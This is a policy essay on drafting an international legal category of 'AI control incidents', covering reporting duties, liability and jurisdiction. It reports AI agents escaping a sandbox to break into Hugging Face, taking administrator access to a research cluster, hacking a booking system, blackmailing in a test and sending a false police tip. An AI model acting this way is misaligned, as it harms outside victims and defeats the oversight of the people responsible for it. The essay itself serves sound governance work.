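In June 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that the technology could cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. A category can treat the two causes alike, as the OECD's definition does. The best reason to do so is that a victim can immediately report a break-in and what was taken, but may not know who was responsible. Hugging Face did not know when it announced the break-in on 16 July. If its duty to report had depended on an AI system having acted alone, it could not have known whether the duty applied.

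A category this broad needs a severity threshold, and drafters find severity hard to define. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed framework, criticises the use of the undefined term "severe risk" to trigger duties on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability. It compares this with the 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. A category based on harm also reveals little about whether developers are losing control of their systems, because it mixes those cases with ordinary crime. It seems better suited to statistics and to reports from victims.

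### Loss of control without injury

Whether a break-in hurts anyone is partly luck. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did little harm to its customers, but with the same access to a hospital they might have stopped treatment. If a law requires reports only when an incident causes enough injury, the duty to report depends on which target the agents happened to find useful.

Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries track near misses as part of their safety systems, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The July attack suggests how one might help. A team at OpenAI noticed forbidden internet use in late May, about six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. If the law had required a report, someone would have had to write down what had happened and what the company proposed to do about it. That might not have prevented the attack, since the people who saw the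 warning signs did not explain their meaning to those who needed to know, but a compulsory report is one of the few things that reliably makes teams share information.

The objection to a category for loss of control is that the term has no agreed definition. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and urged governments and developers to agree on a definition and detection criteria. Stix and colleagues worry about "crying wolf": if officials hear the phrase applied to every misbehaving program, they may come to regard the danger as speculative. Drafters could avoid much of this by omitting the phrase and listing events an engineer can confirm, such as an agent leaving its test environment or switching off a monitor.

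### Failure to contain or supervise

Article 12 of the Budapest Convention makes a company liable for poor supervision only when a human under its authority has committed an offence for its benefit. A version that covered AI agents might read: "A company is liable if a lack of supervision or control by people in its leading positions made it possible for an AI system it runs to do something that would be an offence under this Convention if a person had done it intentionally."

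The new version drops the requirement that the company benefit, because OpenAI gained nothing from the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 doesn't specify what state of mind to assume when a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and the last few words of the new version do.

There are good reasons for this approach. It punishes a choice that people made, so no court has to decide whether a model had intent. It is also familiar, because the parties to the Budapest Convention have already agreed to hold companies responsible for offences by staff they failed to supervise. The convention's explanatory report expects companies to take "appropriate and reasonable measures", which recommendations from Stix and colleagues could help define. They recommend giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires, and checking whether it needs each tool and what harm it could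 do with it. A court could ask, for example, whether agents being tested for hacking ability needed a live connection to a service for installing software.

OpenAI could reply that it had tested its sandbox. With so little established practice, the first few cases would depend on expert witnesses. A worse risk is that if a company can be fined when a dangerous test goes wrong, it may run fewer dangerous tests, and everyone will know less about what its models can do. Winshell also describes how SB 53 lost liability provisions in the legislature, so this approach is probably the most politically difficult of the four.

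A treaty could use more than one of these approaches, since they serve different purposes. It would work best if loss of control triggered the duty to report and punishment required carelessness. Reporting and punishment should stay separate, because companies would avoid filing reports if each one amounted to an admission of poor supervision.

### Thresholds and states of mind

Whichever approach drafters choose, they have to decide how serious an event must be to count. SB 53's test for deception depends on how much catastrophic risk has increased, which nobody can measure. It is easier to check a fact, such as whether an agent reached somebody else's computer.

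Drafters could also set a different threshold for each duty. They could require a company to log every escape, report the ones that reached outsiders, and pay a penalty only where it had been careless. The threshold for logging can be low because an unnecessary log entry does little harm.

A reporting duty doesn't require a guilty mind, but its deadline has to run from some moment, and that moment depends on what the company knows. If the deadline ran only from when senior managers understood the problem, a company with bad internal communication would get more time than one with good communication. It would be fairer to start from when any employee responsible for monitoring notices the problem.

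Requiring intention would make a new offence redundant, because a company that intended the break-in has already committed the existing access offence. Negligence seems the right standard for fines. Recklessness about containment, such as ignoring repeated warnings that agents were escaping, could justify a criminal charge.

### Tests, researchers and revision

The EU exempts research and testing from its AI Act, and SB 53 excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke. Such exemptions make sense because a developer should be trying to make its models behave as badly as possible before release, and it will try less hard if it must report each success to the government. But the known break-ins of July 2026 came out of tests, and OpenAI now wants the law to cover training and evaluation. Drafters could exempt only misbehaviour that stays inside the test environment. A developer would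 not have to report that it got a model to lie in a sealed environment, but it would have to report any leak from that environment. This would also give developers a reason to check that their test environments are secure.

Outside researchers need legal protection from the start. The American hacking law still has no exemption for good-faith research, four decades after Congress widened it. An AI treaty could include one that covers research into harmful behaviour in general as well as security flaws, so that a tester who shows that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice has the same protection as one who finds a flaw in a server. A university laboratory whose agent escapes should probably still have to report it, because the owner of the computer it enters suffers just as much when the agent comes from a researcher.

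Employees are often the first to know about an incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. The governments that signed the Paris Call promised whistleblowers confidential channels and freedom from retaliation. California tried something similar in SB 53, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Drafters who want reports of failed safeguards should make sure whistleblower protection covers the engineers who maintain those safeguards.

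The categories also have to be kept current. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a classification based on AI methods and written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". But if the categories are revised constantly, nobody can compare one year with the next. Legal texts can also age quickly. For example, the UN cybercrime convention's article on intimate images probably leaves out deepfakes.

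One solution is for the treaty to define the event briefly and leave the deadlines, thresholds and examples to an annex that the parties can change by vote. Similarly, parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals can tighten the limits on listed chemicals without ratifying the treaty again.

### A model built, run and harmful in three countries

Suppose a company in California builds a model and a freight firm in Poland runs it as an agent. Trying to speed up a delivery, the agent breaks into a port's scheduling system in Ghana and stops ships from loading for a day. The victim is in Ghana, but none of the logs are. The people who set the task and decided what the agent could access are in Poland. The company in California knows whether the same thing has happened elsewhere and can change the model.

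The Budapest Convention would let Ghana prosecute if there were an offence to charge, but it doesn't rank competing claims to jurisdiction. Each of the three states might assume that another will act, as with computer worms.

A treaty could divide the work in advance. The Polish firm would notify the port and the Polish authority, which would pass the report to Ghana and the United States within a day or so. Ghana would handle compensation for the harm, and the developer's home state would decide whether the model needed changing. If either of the other states did nothing, Ghana could require it to put the case before its own authorities and report the outcome. The cybercrime treaties already provide for this when a state refuses to extradite a citizen.

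Evidence would need a stricter rule than the cybercrime treaties contain. They let one state ask another to have data preserved, but records of what agents did can disappear before anyone abroad knows there is a case. OpenAI wiped its agents' messages in July when it rebuilt the service they had crashed. The duty to keep logs should therefore begin when the incident happens. Sidhu and colleagues would also want a record of the permissions and safeguards in place at the time, since the logs alone may not show why the agent could do what it did.

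All of this depends on the United States taking part. The companies behind the strongest public models are American, so under a treaty without the United States, Ghana would get little more than a report from Poland.

### A sample definition

The following definition borrows its name from the Paris Call.

> An AI control incident is an event in which an AI system, without any person intending it to:
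>
> (a) enters, alters or disrupts a computer system without the permission of whoever controls that system; or
>
> (b) evades, disables or deceives a safeguard meant to confine, monitor or stop it.
>
> This applies whether the AI system was in training, under test or in use, and whether or not anyone was at fault or harm followed. Behaviour inside a test environment is not an incident if its effects stayed there and the safeguards around it held. Breaking a website's terms of use is not, by itself, acting without permission. Nothing in this definition reduces any person's liability.

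Part (a) depends on the computer owner's permission, not on limits set by the AI's developer. Anthropic's instructions put no limits on where Claude could look, and a definition based on such limits would reward developers for setting none.

The phrase "without any person intending it to" means the category covers break-ins that the access offence excludes because nobody intended them. A company could avoid the duty to report by claiming that it intended its agent to break in, but it would then be admitting to a crime.

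The company running the AI system would have to tell the owner of an affected computer as soon as it identified the owner, and report to its national authority within 72 hours. It would have 15 days to report an incident that affected only its own computers.

The attack on Hugging Face is an incident under both parts, because the agents entered another company's servers and escaped their sandbox to do so. The forbidden internet use in late May would already have been an incident under part (b), so OpenAI would have had to report it to the authorities in June.

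**An escape with no outside victim** falls under part (b). On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. Nobody outside the company lost anything, but a government trying to judge how well developers can confine their systems would want to know about it.

An attack ordered by a person is not an AI control incident. If a thief tells an agent to get into a bank, the thief intended the access and has committed an ordinary offence, even if the agent chose the bank. But the case of the Australian whose agent allegedly hacked a booking system to get him into a full fitness class would count if he wanted a place in the class and never imagined a hack.

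Bad behaviour inside a closed test does not count as an incident. When Claude 4 resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's experiment, the engineer and his affair were part of the scenario, and the blackmail had no effect outside it. If a model in a closed coding test switched off the developer's real monitoring, that would be an incident, because a safeguard around the test would have failed.

**The false tip** is the hardest case. Fortune reported that in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anyone may fill in the site's tip form, so the agent did not enter a system without permission. Part (b) applies only if the agent had to get round a restriction to reach the site.

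A third part covering false statements to outsiders would include the tip, but it would also include every incorrect email an AI assistant sends. Limiting it to statements to the police would still cover the tip but would exclude other cases, such as a false complaint to somebody's employer. A better answer would address the police's own objection that the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip was "unacceptable". A company could have a wider duty to tell anyone its agent had misled or disturbed, whether or not the event was serious enough to report to the government.

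The table compares the sample definition with SB 53 and with the wording that OpenAI has proposed.

| Case | SB 53 as signed | OpenAI's proposed wording | Sample definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Not reportable according to the state, though arguable as deception | Covered | Incident, report within 72 hours |
| Escape with no outside victim | Only if deception materially raised catastrophic risk | Probably not, as no third party is involved | Incident, report within 15 days |
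| Attack ordered by a person | Generally not reportable | Unclear, because the wording does not mention who gave the order | Not an incident, but a crime by the person |
| Bad behaviour in a closed test | Not reportable if the test was designed to elicit it | Possibly covered, because "could bypass" may include a successful practice attack | Not an incident |
| False tip to the police | Not reportable | Not covered | Only if the agent evaded a safeguard |

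### Overbreadth, volume and blame

Companies will fairly object that the sample definition covers trivial incidents. An agent that deletes the wrong folder on a customer's computer has altered a system without permission, and millions of people now use agents. The exclusion for terms of use only partly addresses this. An annex could also exempt damage that the user can undo and that affects nobody else. Some trivial cases would remain, as they do under the access offence, which in Britain covers a mistyped password. Under this definition, though, the consequence is having to fill in a form rather than a prison sentence.

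The number of reports worries officials as well as companies. OpenAI told California's Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Ten developers with similar records would file about 800 reports, which a small office could read. Firms that only use agents could file far more, and Sidhu and colleagues note that the companies' own staff already spend a good deal of time on heavy volumes of alerts. Starting with developers and adding other firms later would give an authority time to learn which reports are useful.

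Underreporting may be the bigger problem. The National Academies panel expected police forces to resist a cybercrime code that made their figures look worse, and companies have the same motive to avoid reporting AI incidents, especially shortly before or after they sell shares to the public. The developer that monitors its agents most closely will also have the most incidents to report, and newspapers will rank companies by the total. American aviation regulators encourage reporting by normally waiving the penalty for pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days. A similar rule for AI would prevent a company's report from being used against it, but the company could still be penalised for carelessness that investigators proved from other evidence.

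The objection about blame is that phrases such as "rogue AI" and even "autonomous misbehaviour" make the machine the culprit, which a company's lawyers can use in its defence. Guterres warned against letting AI become "a convenient alibi" when he spoke to the Security Council about military uses on 24 November, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also said that accountability must reach the companies that build these systems.

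The name "revenge porn" may have helped to make the first English offence too narrow. "AI control incident" is a duller name, but it draws attention to the control that somebody should have kept. The last sentence of the sample definition also helps, because it would prevent a defendant from using an official classification as a defence. Stix and colleagues give another reason to keep the model's supposed motives out of the text. They expect some losses of control to come from malfunctions in systems whose goals are acceptable. The port in Ghana would lose a day's work whether the cause was a malfunction or a bad goal.

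### Where the cybercrime comparison fails

New offences and statistical codes often made little difference to the number of cybercrime cases, probably because so many offenders are anonymous or abroad. AI developers are usually easy to find and keep logs, so the wording of the law should matter more for AI than it did for hacking. The events of 2026 fit that expectation, since the most obvious thing missing was a legal category that applied.

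AI companies are easy to find, but they can also lobby through several trade associations, which the teenage hackers of 1986 did not have. SB 53 became much narrower in its last weeks. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, recalls that eight of California's members of Congress intervened over SB 1047, the earlier bill that the governor vetoed. Anyone drafting an international category should expect the same pressure over its wording. Internet companies and security firms put similar pressure on the Budapest negotiators, but they mostly feared becoming accomplices to other people's crimes, whereas AI developers would be the main subjects of the rules.

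AI cases also differ in who holds the evidence. In a hacking case, the victim and the internet providers hold much of it, while in an AI case, the company under investigation holds most of it and may refuse to share it. California, for example, has accused OpenAI of refusing to give details of its 80 losses of control. But a remedy can do more in an AI case. Convicting one hacker has no effect on the others, while an order to change a model can alter the behaviour of every copy the developer runs.

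It would not reach the copies that other people run. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the signatories of the Paris Call acknowledged the risk that users will remove the model's safeguards. RAND adds that developers and governments may be unable to monitor how people use or modify such models. If an agent built on one of them breaks into a hospital, the developer may not know, and the person who launched it may be as hard to find as any other hacker.
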